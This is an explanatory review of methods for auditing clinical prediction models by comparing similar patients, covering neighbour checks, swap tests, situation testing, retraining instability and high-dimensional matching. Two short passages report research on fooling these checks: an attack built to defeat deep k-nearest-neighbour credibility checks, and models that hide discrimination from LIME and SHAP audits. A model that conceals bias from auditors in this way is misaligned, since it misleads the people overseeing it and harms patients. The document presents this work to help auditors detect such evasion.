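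Fleisher makes a version of this objection with the example of a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. Ben-David and colleagues describe a related problem with repairing an inconsistent model. Suppose ten similar patients need intensive care and the model recommends it for only one. The other nine have grounds for complaint, but the quickest way to make the model consistent is to withdraw that one recommendation, which helps none of the patients.

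Something similar happens with real data. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) trained models on anonymised records, in which coarser values make each person identical to at least $k-1$ others. On census data, once $k$ reached 10, the average difference between neighbours' outputs (weighted by similarity) was almost zero. The outputs agreed because the anonymisation had erased the differences between the inputs. Accuracy fell, and at $k=100$ the gap between men's and women's true positive rates had risen from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against reading the agreement as fairer treatment.

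A model can also use its inputs well and still be wrong in the same way across a whole neighbourhood. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A search for an asthma patient's neighbours would return other asthma patients, all with the same misleadingly low risk scores.

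### Adding the outcomes

If the neighbours' recorded outcomes are sound, they can reveal a shared error of this kind. Two methods from 2018 use these outcomes to check individual predictions.

Heinrich Jiang and colleagues proposed the trust score for models that predict classes. It first discards training cases that have few others nearby, since these are more likely to be unusual or mislabelled. It then divides the distance from the query to the nearest remaining case of any other class by the distance to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class. Suppose the model predicts that a patient will survive, the nearest survivor is at a distance of 0.5, and the nearest patient who died is at 0.2. The trust score is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and a value below 1 is a warning. The score uses the neighbours' labels rather than the model's outputs for them, so the model can't get a high score by making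 the same mistake on all of them.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified a model's errors better than the model's own confidence did on many datasets with a small or moderate number of features, but that this advantage largely disappeared on complex images. In 2019, Charles Corbière and colleagues similarly found that the trust score did well on handwritten digits but worse than the model's own confidence on harder collections of photographs. This may be because distances mean less when there are very many features. The method is also better suited to labels that are nearly certain, such as what a photograph shows, than to whether a patient dies. Some patients with a true 8% risk die, and one of them may be the query's nearest neighbour.

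Deep k-nearest neighbours, by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, checks a neural network at every layer of its calculation.

1. Run the query through the network and record the internal numbers at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the training cases with the most similar numbers and look up their true labels.
3. For each possible class, count how many of these labels differ from it.
4. Compare the count with those for held-out cases whose true class is known.

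The method predicts the class that does best in this comparison. Suppose 30 of 300 labels differ from that class, and only 4% of held-out cases had 30 or more labels that differed from their true class. The prediction's credibility is then 4%, and a user should be wary of it. Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility tended to be low for unfamiliar inputs and for inputs that an attacker had altered to fool the network. In 2019, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner designed an attack specifically for this method that succeeded far more often than earlier attacks. Matching labels at every layer therefore don't rule out an attack by someone who knows how the check works.

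### When a sharp change is correct

A large gap between a model's outputs for similar patients shows that the output changes sharply, but the sharp change may be right. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. A person is nearly the same the day before the qualifying birthday and the day after, but the law deliberately treats the two cases differently.

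Medicine has such cut-offs too. Guidelines commonly recommend considering surgery for men with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, once it reaches 5.5 cm. A model that predicts who will have surgery within a year should therefore give very different scores to a man at 5.4 cm and one at 5.6 cm. The same gap would be suspicious in a model that predicts whether the artery would rupture without surgery, because the artery wall doesn't weaken suddenly at 5.5 cm.

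A limit on how fast the output may change would therefore penalize the surgery model for its best feature. A smoother model would meet the limit, but it would underestimate the chance of surgery just above the cut-off and overestimate it just below.

### Matched vignettes for language models

With language models, researchers can create very close neighbours by writing a short clinical case, or vignette, and changing one detail that should not affect the answer. In the largest such study, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income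 patients.

A difference that large is not noise, but smaller ones could be. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 medical-exam questions, first as written and then with a sentence giving the patient's race and sex. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) changed. Some of the constructed patients were odd because the software kept the patient's age if it found one in the opening words and otherwise wrote 45, which could put a 45-year-old at the start of a question about a newborn.

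Unlike an ordinary risk model, a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens by running 16 unchanged vignettes ten times each. Their main model's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The tasks differ, but a change rate of 20.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models concerned change their answers when the input stays the same.

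Nor does a change rate at the floor show that a model is fair. Suppose it recommends an opioid with probability $p$ for one version of a case and $p'$ for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of getting two different answers is

$$p(1-p')+p'(1-p)=\big[p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\big]+(p-p')^2$$

The term in square brackets is the average of the two versions' floors, so a real difference between the versions' rates adds only its square to the disagreement. If the model recommends opioids to 50% of White patients and 60% of otherwise identical Black patients, the answers will differ in 50% of pairs. But the floor for the White patients alone is also 50%, so an analyst comparing the two figures would find no difference. Counting the direction of each change reveals it, because the model recommends an opioid to the Black patient alone in 30% of pairs and to the White patient alone in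 20%.

The most careful of these studies found very little bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used six pain cases of their own and, for 17 of the configurations, 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared with four races and two sexes, either stated or suggested only through a name. Across 58,080 responses, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. On the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain rating (out of ten) in 237 of 238 comparisons.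 Their opioid results were less precise, and in nine of 238 comparisons they could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

This doesn't contradict the finding about LGBTQIA+ patients, since Young and Matthews studied other groups and a different decision. They also mention an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use harmfully changed patients' priority but race did not. Some of these details can matter medically. For example, a doctor may rightly hesitate to discharge someone who has nowhere to recover. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore list in advance which details could defensibly change which decisions, and exclude those combinations from claims of bias.

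Young and Matthews also found agreement that meant nothing. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Their ratings were identical across races because they weren't assessing the patient, so the researchers removed the ratings from the main study. In the main study, consistent models still disagreed widely with each other. One recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of responses to the clinician's cases, and another in 93%. Each treated patients of different races similarly, but they can hardly both be right about the dose.

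Changes in tone seem to affect models more than changes in race or sex. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that even typos and extra white space in patients' messages made a model's treatment recommendations less accurate. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. The study changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the case in a more colourful or anxious tone, producing 6,232 scenarios in all. The models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its agreement fell by ten points when the tone was colourful.

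A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of change, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0, GPT-4o 3.6 and Llama-3.3-70B 3.5. MedGemma-27B lost the least, 1.3 points, but was also the least accurate of the five on the original cases. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but their stability is partly a result of how these cases were chosen. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

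## Tracing the cause of a disagreement

When a model gives two similar patients very different scores, the fault may lie in the model, the records or the choice of matching features, or there may be no fault. In the five-neighbour example, the query case scored 0.62 and neighbour E scored 0.21. Such a gap has five common causes, listed here with the easiest to test first.

| Possible cause | Test |
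|---|---|
| The scores are close but fall on either side of a cut-off | Compare the scores instead of the classes |
| A value is missing or miscoded | Check both records against the originals, correct them and rerun the model |
| The patients differ on a relevant feature left out of the match | Exchange features between the two records and run the model on the results |
| The model discriminates against a group | Compare similar people inside and outside the group |
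| The gap is an accident of training | Retrain the model and see whether the gap remains |

### Cut-offs and faulty data

According to *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice*, British guidelines recommend statins for patients whose cardiovascular risk is above 10% on the QRISK3 calculator. Patients at 9.9% and 10.1% therefore get different advice. If a model reports only classes, the user can test whether the query case is near a cut-off by changing its details slightly, one at a time. A patient whose class changes with one extra year of age is probably near the cut-off, although a sudden jump in the score could also change the class. A cut-off cannot explain the gap with E, because the two scores are 41 points apart.

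Faulty data can create a gap of any size. A creatinine level of 97 in one unit is 1.1 in another, so a record with the wrong unit can make healthy kidneys look close to failure. Missing values are harder to notice because software often fills them in. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained models to predict deaths among covid-19 patients. They dropped any variable missing for more than 90% of patients and replaced other missing values with the median, which can make two patients appear to match on a blood test that only one of them had.

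The user should look at the values the model received, then rerun it with each filled-in value replaced by a low and then a high plausible one. If E's output ranges from 0.20 to 0.60 depending on a test that was not done, the hospital needs the test result before it can judge the gap. Correcting a feature used for matching also changes the distance between the patients, so the user should then repeat the search for neighbours.

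### The swap test

If the data are sound, the swap test shows how much of the gap comes from the matching features and how much from the model's other inputs. The analyst builds two hybrid patients, each with some features from the query case and the rest from E, and runs the model on both.

| Record | Matching features | Other features | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query case | query's | query's | 0.62 |
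| Hybrid 1 | E's | query's | 0.57 |
| Hybrid 2 | query's | E's | 0.28 |
| Neighbour E | E's | E's | 0.21 |

There are two ways to turn the query case into E. Exchanging the matching features first lowers the output by 0.05, and exchanging the others then lowers it by 0.36. In the opposite order, the other features lower it by 0.34 and the matching features by 0.07. The averages are

$$\text{matching}=\frac{0.05+0.07}{2}=0.06,\qquad \text{other}=\frac{0.36+0.34}{2}=0.35$$

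which add up to the full gap of 0.41. So most of the gap comes from features that the search ignored. Had the matching features accounted for most of it, the model would be reacting strongly to the small differences that remain between close matches, such as a single year of age.

The analyst can then exchange the other features one at a time. Suppose the patient in the query case takes a drug that suppresses the immune system and E doesn't, and removing only the drug from her record lowers the model's output from 0.62 to 0.31. The drug accounts for most of the gap between her output and E's. If A, B and D take it too and C doesn't, it would also explain why the five neighbours fell into two groups. A doctor can judge whether the drug should make that much difference. If it should, it belongs among the matching features, and a new search will show whether the model is consistent among patients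 who take it. If the feature behind the gap is instead the hospital ward, the model is probably at fault.

The swap test uses the black box's own outputs, whereas Nugent and Cunningham's system relied on a local regression to generate its text about feature differences. The test can find only causes that are among the model's inputs. A patient's frailty may justify a higher score, but it can't have caused one if the model has no information about it.

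The average can mislead when features interact. Suppose the score is high only when a patient has both the matching features and the other features of the query case, so that both hybrids score 0.21. Whichever group the analyst exchanges first then accounts for the whole gap, and each group's average is half the gap. Reporting the results for both orders shows that the attribution depends on the order.

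Like other constructed records, a hybrid may describe a patient who could not exist. For example, it could list more neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, than white cells in total. Features that depend on each other should therefore be changed together. It also helps to look for a real patient who resembles the hybrid and check that the model gives that patient a similar score.

A dishonest supplier could exploit the differences between hybrids and real records. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but appeared unbiased on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. A similar model could also pass a swap test.

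### Choosing SHAP's comparison patients

SHAP extends the swap test to individual features by filling in absent features from a set of comparison records. If E is the only comparison record, the SHAP values add up to the gap of 0.41. An exact calculation needs an output for every combination of features, which means 1,024 records for ten features.

Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024), in *The Dynamics of Explainability*, describe a dashboard that lets users choose the comparison records. They demonstrated it with 297 heart-disease records and a model that was about 87% accurate. Users can limit the comparison to patients in the same class as the query case or to those in the opposite class. In their example, the model gives a 72% probability of being healthy to a 41-year-old patient with one major heart vessel visible on a scan. Changing the number of visible vessels to zero raises the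 probability to 90%, and changing it to two reverses the classification.

The usual SHAP chart does not make this clear, because the average patient in the training data also has a value of one. Patients in the opposite class average two, and comparing the query case with them shows that a higher number would count against a healthy classification. In the dashboard, changing the patient's fasting blood sugar from normal to high also raised the probability of being healthy to 87%, an odd result that a cardiologist should question.

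Users can also hold chosen features constant, much as matching does. When Pawar and colleagues fixed age, sex, blood pressure and other basic details for another patient, the result of a more advanced test, for thalassaemia, became more important. Fixing the matching features helps users find which other features separate two patients. But the patients in the opposite class may not be close to the query case, so the user should restrict the comparison to near neighbours. The tool's developers had not yet tested it with clinicians.

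### Using several neighbours at once

A swap test compares the query case with one neighbour at a time. *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2024) looks for the feature that best separates a person from all the similar people in the other class. It uses computational argumentation, which represents conflicting claims as a network in which some claims weaken others. In its worked example, a model predicts that one person earns $50,000 or less and that five similar people earn more.

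| Person | Employer | Education | Race | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query case | local government | bachelor's | Black | low |
| 1 | private | bachelor's | White | high |
| 2 | local government | high school | White | high |
| 3 | local government | bachelor's | White | high |
| 4 | private | master's | White | high |
| 5 | local government | master's | White | high |

The method works as follows:

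1. Treat each feature value, such as "race: Black", as a possible reason for the low prediction, with a starting weight of 1.
2. When a neighbour in the other class has a different value for that feature, let all of the neighbour's values attack the query case's value.
3. Set the strength of each attack to the share of neighbours who have the attacking value and also differ from the query case on the attacked feature.
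4. Recalculate the weights until they settle. The value with the lowest final weight is the suggested reason.

If $s(a)$ is the weight of value $a$ and $\pi(b,a)$ is the strength of the attack from $b$, the final weights satisfy

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_b \pi(b,a)\,s(b)}$$

The final weights are 0.29 for race, 0.39 for education and 0.48 for employer. Race has the lowest weight because all five neighbours differ from the query case on it, compared with three on education and two on employer. In this small table, a reader can reach the same conclusion without the calculation, since person 3 differs from the query case only in race. The method is more useful when there are a dozen features and no person differs from the query case in just one.

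Waller and colleagues applied this method to 7,252 people in a census dataset whom a model had classified as low earners. For 70% of them, all five neighbours were also classified as low earners, so there was no disagreement to explain. The suggested reasons included being Black for 245 people and being White for 86, although the dataset has about nine times as many White people as Black people. The reasons included being female for 595 people and being male for 130.

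They also planted a bias by giving each person a random 0 or 1 and making the classification depend only on that value. The method identified the planted feature whenever a neighbour had a different class, but only 56% of the people tested had such a neighbour among their five. If the search had ignored the planted feature, all five neighbours would have shared the person's value only about 3% of the time. The search probably counted the feature as part of similarity and so favoured people with the same value. With 15 neighbours, the method found the bias for 85% of people.

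The method never runs the model on altered records, so it can only show that a feature correlates with the different classification. If all the high-scoring neighbours are also left-handed, handedness will look as suspicious as race. A swap test on the suggested feature can show whether it causes the difference. A later method, in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025), lets users challenge a finding of bias by questioning the quality of the neighbourhood, including whether it is diverse enough.

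### Situation testing

When the suspected cause is discrimination, changing only the recorded race or sex shows whether the model uses it directly. Situation testing looks for a wider pattern around one person. As Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, it adapts a legal method for proving discrimination. For a woman whom a bank has refused a loan, the analyst finds the $k$ most similar women and the $k$ most similar men, then compares the share of each group that the bank refused:

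$$\Delta p=p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}}$$

If the bank refused nine of 15 similar women and two of 15 similar men, the difference is 0.47. Alvarez and Ruggieri subtract a margin for chance,

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{women}}(1-p_{\text{women}})+p_{\text{men}}(1-p_{\text{men}})}{k}}$$

which is 0.25 here. The result is still well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With five people in each group, three refusals against one would not be enough.

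Alvarez and Ruggieri object that matching men and women on salary accepts the salaries as given, even if discrimination has already lowered women's pay. Their version still matches the woman with other women on her actual finances, but it estimates what her finances would have been if she were a man and matches her with men on that basis. In their example, a woman who earns $35,000 would have earned an estimated $50,796 as a man. On simulated data with 1,712 women and $k=15$, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women and the new version flagged 288.

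The two versions test for different things. The simulated bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000, regardless of sex, so it treated people with equal finances equally. The new version detects that women had less money to begin with, which matters for justice but does not explain why a model scored two matched people differently. It also requires a causal model of how sex affects income, and people may reasonably disagree about that model.

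Even in the 55 ordinary cases, the similar women's finances averaged $224,837 under the bank's formula, just below the cut-off, while the similar men's averaged $227,919, just above it. The test therefore flagged small differences near a cut-off, and 44 of the 55 cases were statistically significant. Anyone using the test should check how closely the two groups match and how near they are to the cut-off before concluding that a model discriminates.

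*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses situation testing to decide when a model should not make a prediction. Its system, IFAC, first checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup that the model tends to treat badly. If so, it compares the ten most similar people from a favoured group, such as white men, with the ten most similar people outside that group. A difference of more than 0.3 in their rates of favourable results counts as unfair. IFAC then takes the model's confidence into account.

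| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Judged fair | keep it | abstain |
| Judged unfair | abstain and refer it to a person | reverse it |

Reversing predictions automatically is the most questionable part. Lenders and colleagues argue that predictions that are both unfair and uncertain are probably wrong, but they found that relying more on reversals reduced accuracy. A standard system that abstained only on uncertain predictions raised a random forest's accuracy on income data from 78% to 83%, but its rate of wrongly predicting a low income differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. IFAC reached 80% accuracy and halved the largest gap between groups.

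One example shows why a person should review the flagged cases. IFAC rejected low-income predictions for two Black women in their thirties who worked in management, because most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men matched to one woman had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might let her prediction stand. The men matched to the other woman had the same education and hours as she did, so her prediction had no obvious justification. Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti's *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* describes an interface that helps reviewers make this comparison by highlighting every feature on which a match differs from the person under review.

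IFAC compares the neighbours' recorded incomes, so it does not show whether the model would give similar white men a higher prediction. A hospital that wants to know whether its model treats men and women differently should run the model on both groups of neighbours.

### Retraining the model

Sometimes a gap exists only because of how training happened to turn out. Equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. It can arise when developers choose a different type of model, or when they retrain the same type with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the argument that this creates a "crisis of justifiability". Someone refused by one model can reasonably object if an equally accurate one would have approved the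 loan.

Recent clinical studies have found many such conflicts. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho compared five types of model on data from 4,377 covid-19 patients. The models' AUCs were almost identical, at 0.85 or 0.86. All five correctly classified the same 66.5% of test patients and misclassified the same 11.5%, so the remaining 22% received conflicting classifications.

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five types of model on data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Doctors commonly use a risk cut-off of 2% for this condition. The three models with the best AUCs put one patient's risk at 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, while the other two put it at 0% and 10%. Estimates for another patient ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the cut-off. Some of the variation arose because two of the models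 systematically overestimated or underestimated risk. The researchers gave all five models the same filled-in values for missing data, so the differences could be larger in practice.

Two models can disagree even if they differ only in their random seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several image models, varying only the starting values in the last layer. The share of images on which at least one copy disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. The ultrasound models had only 546 training images. An image counted even if only one of the 50 copies disagreed, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half the diagnoses were random.

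*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) measures instability for individual patients by retraining a model 100 times. One measure is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient in different classes. If 90 models classify a patient as low-risk and the other ten as high-risk, the flip rate is 18%.

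The following figures are from their simulation, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50% and models trained on 500 people.

| Model | Range with new training data each time | Range with only a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 49 points | 14 points |

In this case, the seed had less than a third of the effect of new training data, though Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. They also tested models on records of heart-attack patients, using a cut-off of 7% for the risk of death within 30 days. Class changes were concentrated among patients with scores near the cut-off. The neural network's scores varied most for high-risk patients, but those scores were so far above the cut-off that the patients' class rarely changed.

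To trace a disagreement between two patients' scores, a developer should compare the gap between them in each retrained model. Suppose one model scores the patients 0.70 and 0.29, and another scores them 0.52 and 0.11. Both scores are 18 points lower in the second model, but the gap is still 0.41, so retraining hasn't removed the disagreement. If most of the retrained models score the two patients within five points of each other, the original gap was probably due to chance in training.

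A hospital with a black-box model can't run this test, so it has to ask the supplier to do it. It could also ask for several retrained copies and refer a patient to a doctor whenever the copies disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that predictions on which all the copies agreed were more accurate overall, but that on chest X-rays the copies still made some of the same mistakes.

The result of a swap test on one model may not apply to its replacement, because equally good models can rely on different features, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found. A gap that persists after retraining may still be medically unjustified. If the model learned to add 40 points for ward 6 from a pattern in its training records, every retrained copy is likely to learn the same thing.

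## Matching patients in high-dimensional clinical records

When a swap test traces a disagreement to a drug that the search ignored, an analyst can add the drug to the matching features and search again. But each feature added this way makes close neighbours harder to find. Matching is difficult in hospital records because they hold hundreds of features and many of the values are missing.

### How neighbours run out

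Suppose that the features are independent and that each is spread evenly over its range. An analyst wants to draw a box around the query case that holds 1% of the reference set. With $m$ features, the box has to span a share $s$ of each feature's range, where

$$s^m=0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=0.01^{1/m}$$

| Matching features | Share of each range | Width in years, if ages run from 18 to 98 |
|---|---|---|
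| 2 | 10% | 8 |
| 10 | 63% | 50 |
| 69 | 94% | 75 |

With 69 features, the "closest" 1% can include patients of almost any age. Enlarging the reference set helps only slowly. To halve the width of the box and keep the same number of patients inside, a hospital needs $2^m$ times as many records for $m$ features, or four times as many for two features and 1,024 times as many for ten.

Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so 7,041 patients (the number in a study described below) average 6.9 per combination. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and the average drops to 0.007.

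Patients vary widely around those averages. Suppose each of 20 illnesses affects 5% of people, independently of the others. About 2,500 of the 7,041 patients then have none of the illnesses, and each has thousands of exact matches. A patient with three of the illnesses has an expected 0.4 exact matches. Real illnesses tend to occur together, which makes some combinations more common than this, but patients with several illnesses are still the hardest to match.

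### Distance concentration

With many features, the nearest patient may be hardly any nearer than the rest. The squared distance between two patients is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and have the same spread, the average of that sum grows in proportion to $m$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt m$. For evenly spread features the ratio is

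$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{average}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.4}{m}}$$

which is 84% for two features, 37% for ten and 14% for 69. As $m$ grows, the distances bunch together around their average.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999). If the relative variance of the distances shrinks to zero as features are added, the farthest case ends up almost as close as the nearest. They also simulated a million evenly spread points. With one feature, the farthest point was around ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. With 10 features it was roughly ten times as far, and with 20 it was four times as far.

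Correlation between features doesn't necessarily help. When Beyer and colleagues made every pair of features correlated, the results hardly changed. But when two hidden quantities determined all the features, the contrast between near and far stayed as strong as with two features, no matter how many features they added. Patient records probably fall somewhere in between. Three measures of kidney function that rise and fall together add little more than one would, while kidney function, smoking and bone density can vary fairly independently.

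The other exception is clustered data. If the query case lies inside a tight cluster, such as patients with the same well-defined illness, the cluster's members are clearly closer to it than everyone else is. It then makes sense to show the whole cluster, though the order of patients within it means little. The original problem still applies to a query case outside every cluster.

Beyer and colleagues also examined 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half the collection was within three times the distance to the nearest image. For 50% of queries, at least half was within three times the distance to the tenth-nearest image. They advise checking that the nearest neighbour is much closer than the average record before relying on it.

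### Hubs

Some cases appear in far more neighbour lists than others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these cases hubs and those that appear in few or no lists antihubs. If every case has five neighbours, the average number of appearances is always five. Radovanović and colleagues simulated 10,000 evenly spread points and measured how lopsided the distribution around that average was. Its skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was 0.12 with three features, 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100.

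Hubs arise because a case near the middle of the data is, on average, closer to the other cases than an outlying case is. This is true with any number of features, but Radovanović and colleagues prove, for bell-shaped data, that the difference grows as features are added. A patient who is close to average on every feature can therefore be a near neighbour of patients who have little in common with each other.

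Suppose one patient appears in 200 lists of five neighbours, and the model scores this patient 50 points too high. The error raises the neighbours' average by ten points in all 200 lists, so reviewers of the local residuals may infer a widespread problem when the cause is a single record. The same error in an antihub's score affects no other patient's consistency check, so the hospital will discover it only if that patient becomes the query case.

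Real data have milder hubs than simulated data with the same number of features. One of the 50 datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined describes 452 heart patients with 279 features. Its skewness rose from 1.98 to 6.77 when they shuffled the values of each feature among the patients, which destroyed the relationships between features. They estimated that the original records varied in only about 22 independent ways. Hubs therefore depend more on how many independent ways patients can differ than on the number of features.

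Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise when a search uses a fixed radius, because whenever patient A is in B's list, B is also in A's. However, some patients then have no neighbours. Other methods keep a fixed number of neighbours and correct the distances instead. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) compare many of these in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*. Some rescale the distances to repair one-sided relationships, in which A is among B's nearest neighbours but B is not among A's. A user can check for this warning sign by seeing whether the query case would appear in its neighbours' own lists.

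### Gaps and codes in patient records

The arithmetic so far has assumed a complete table of measurements, but hospital records have many gaps. These gaps are not random, because doctors order tests when they suspect something. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had five times as many days with laboratory results and almost seven times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients in the first class. If an analyst limits the reference set to patients with complete records, a fairly healthy query patient will tend to get neighbours sicker than she is.

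*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually take blood early in the morning, and that a sample taken at another hour often means someone was worried about the patient. The hour when a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. Two patients with the same potassium level may therefore not be comparable if one had a routine test at 6 a.m. and the other had an urgent test at midnight.

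Filling in missing values with typical ones can create false matches. But if analysts leave a missing feature out of the distance and average over the rest, a patient with only an age and a sex on file can look like a perfect match for thousands of people. A better approach is to treat "not tested" as its own category and to require a minimum number of features recorded for both patients.

Diagnosis codes pose a different problem, because whether a patient has one can depend on the treatment they received. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin and crystalloids, two fluids used to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin costs more, so patients who get it are more likely to have a sepsis code on the bill. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases have the code. A search that matches on the code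 will therefore pair patients who are not equally ill.

Even uncommon errors can matter. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared automatically extracted pneumonia records with a carefully checked set. Mistakes in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate. Narrowing the patient group improved the result, but they warn that a much narrower group may have different biases that are hard to estimate. Strict matching also narrows the group, so it carries the same risk.

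Patients also have different numbers of visits, at irregular intervals. The latest creatinine level may be the same for a patient whose kidneys are failing and one whose kidneys are recovering. Including the rate of change separates them, but it adds another feature to match on for each test the analyst treats this way.

Rare diseases set a harder limit. If a disease affects one patient in 2,000, a reference set of 7,041 contains three or four people who have it, so a list of five neighbours must include someone without it. Adding records from other hospitals would help, but their patients may differ. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses data from a university hospital that treats more complex cases than general hospitals do. The hospital's records rarely contain results for all 39 of the study's blood measurements at the same time.

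### Ten neighbours in Singapore

*Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for predicting which patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol at a public clinic in Singapore would develop complications within five years. For each patient, the method uses 69 variables, most of them about medication, to find the ten most similar of 7,041 training patients, and reports the share of those ten who had complications. The researchers tested it on another 3,018 patients.

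| Model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.766 | 0.746 to 0.785 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.744 to 0.784 |
| Ten neighbours, clinicians' weights | 0.718 | 0.697 to 0.739 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672 to 0.718 |
| Ten neighbours, equal weights | 0.688 | 0.667 to 0.709 |

The neighbours predicted complications less well than the two best models. They beat logistic regression, but that comparison may make them look better than they are. The support vector machine was also linear, so a well-fitted logistic regression should probably have come close to 0.77.

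Three clinicians agreed on the weights, which ranged from 1 for the dose of a single drug to 10 for the number of years with each of three conditions. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight before squaring, so a weight of 10 counts 100 times as much as a weight of 1. If all 69 variables were independent and had the same spread, the three durations would make up 55% of the squared distance, and the distances would vary about as much as they would with nine equally weighted features. In effect, the weighting considerably reduced the number of features, which may be why it helped.

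Filled-in values also affect matching in this study. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was missing for 77% of patients, and Fang and colleagues gave them all a normal value of 6.0. Two randomly chosen patients therefore had a 59% chance of matching exactly on a test that neither had taken. This is mostly harmless here, since the number of patients with a result (2,347) is close to the number with diabetes (2,202), and people without diabetes seldom need the test. But a diabetic patient who missed the test would look healthier than the tested patients, whose average was 7.1.

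In a mock consultation, a doctor entered the details of a 40-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Four of his ten nearest neighbours had developed complications, so the doctor could tell him that four in ten patients like him had done so. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 17% to 69%. Across the whole dataset, 26% of patients developed complications, and a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that his risk is above average. With 50 neighbours and the same 40%, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 54%, but the extra neighbours would be less like him.

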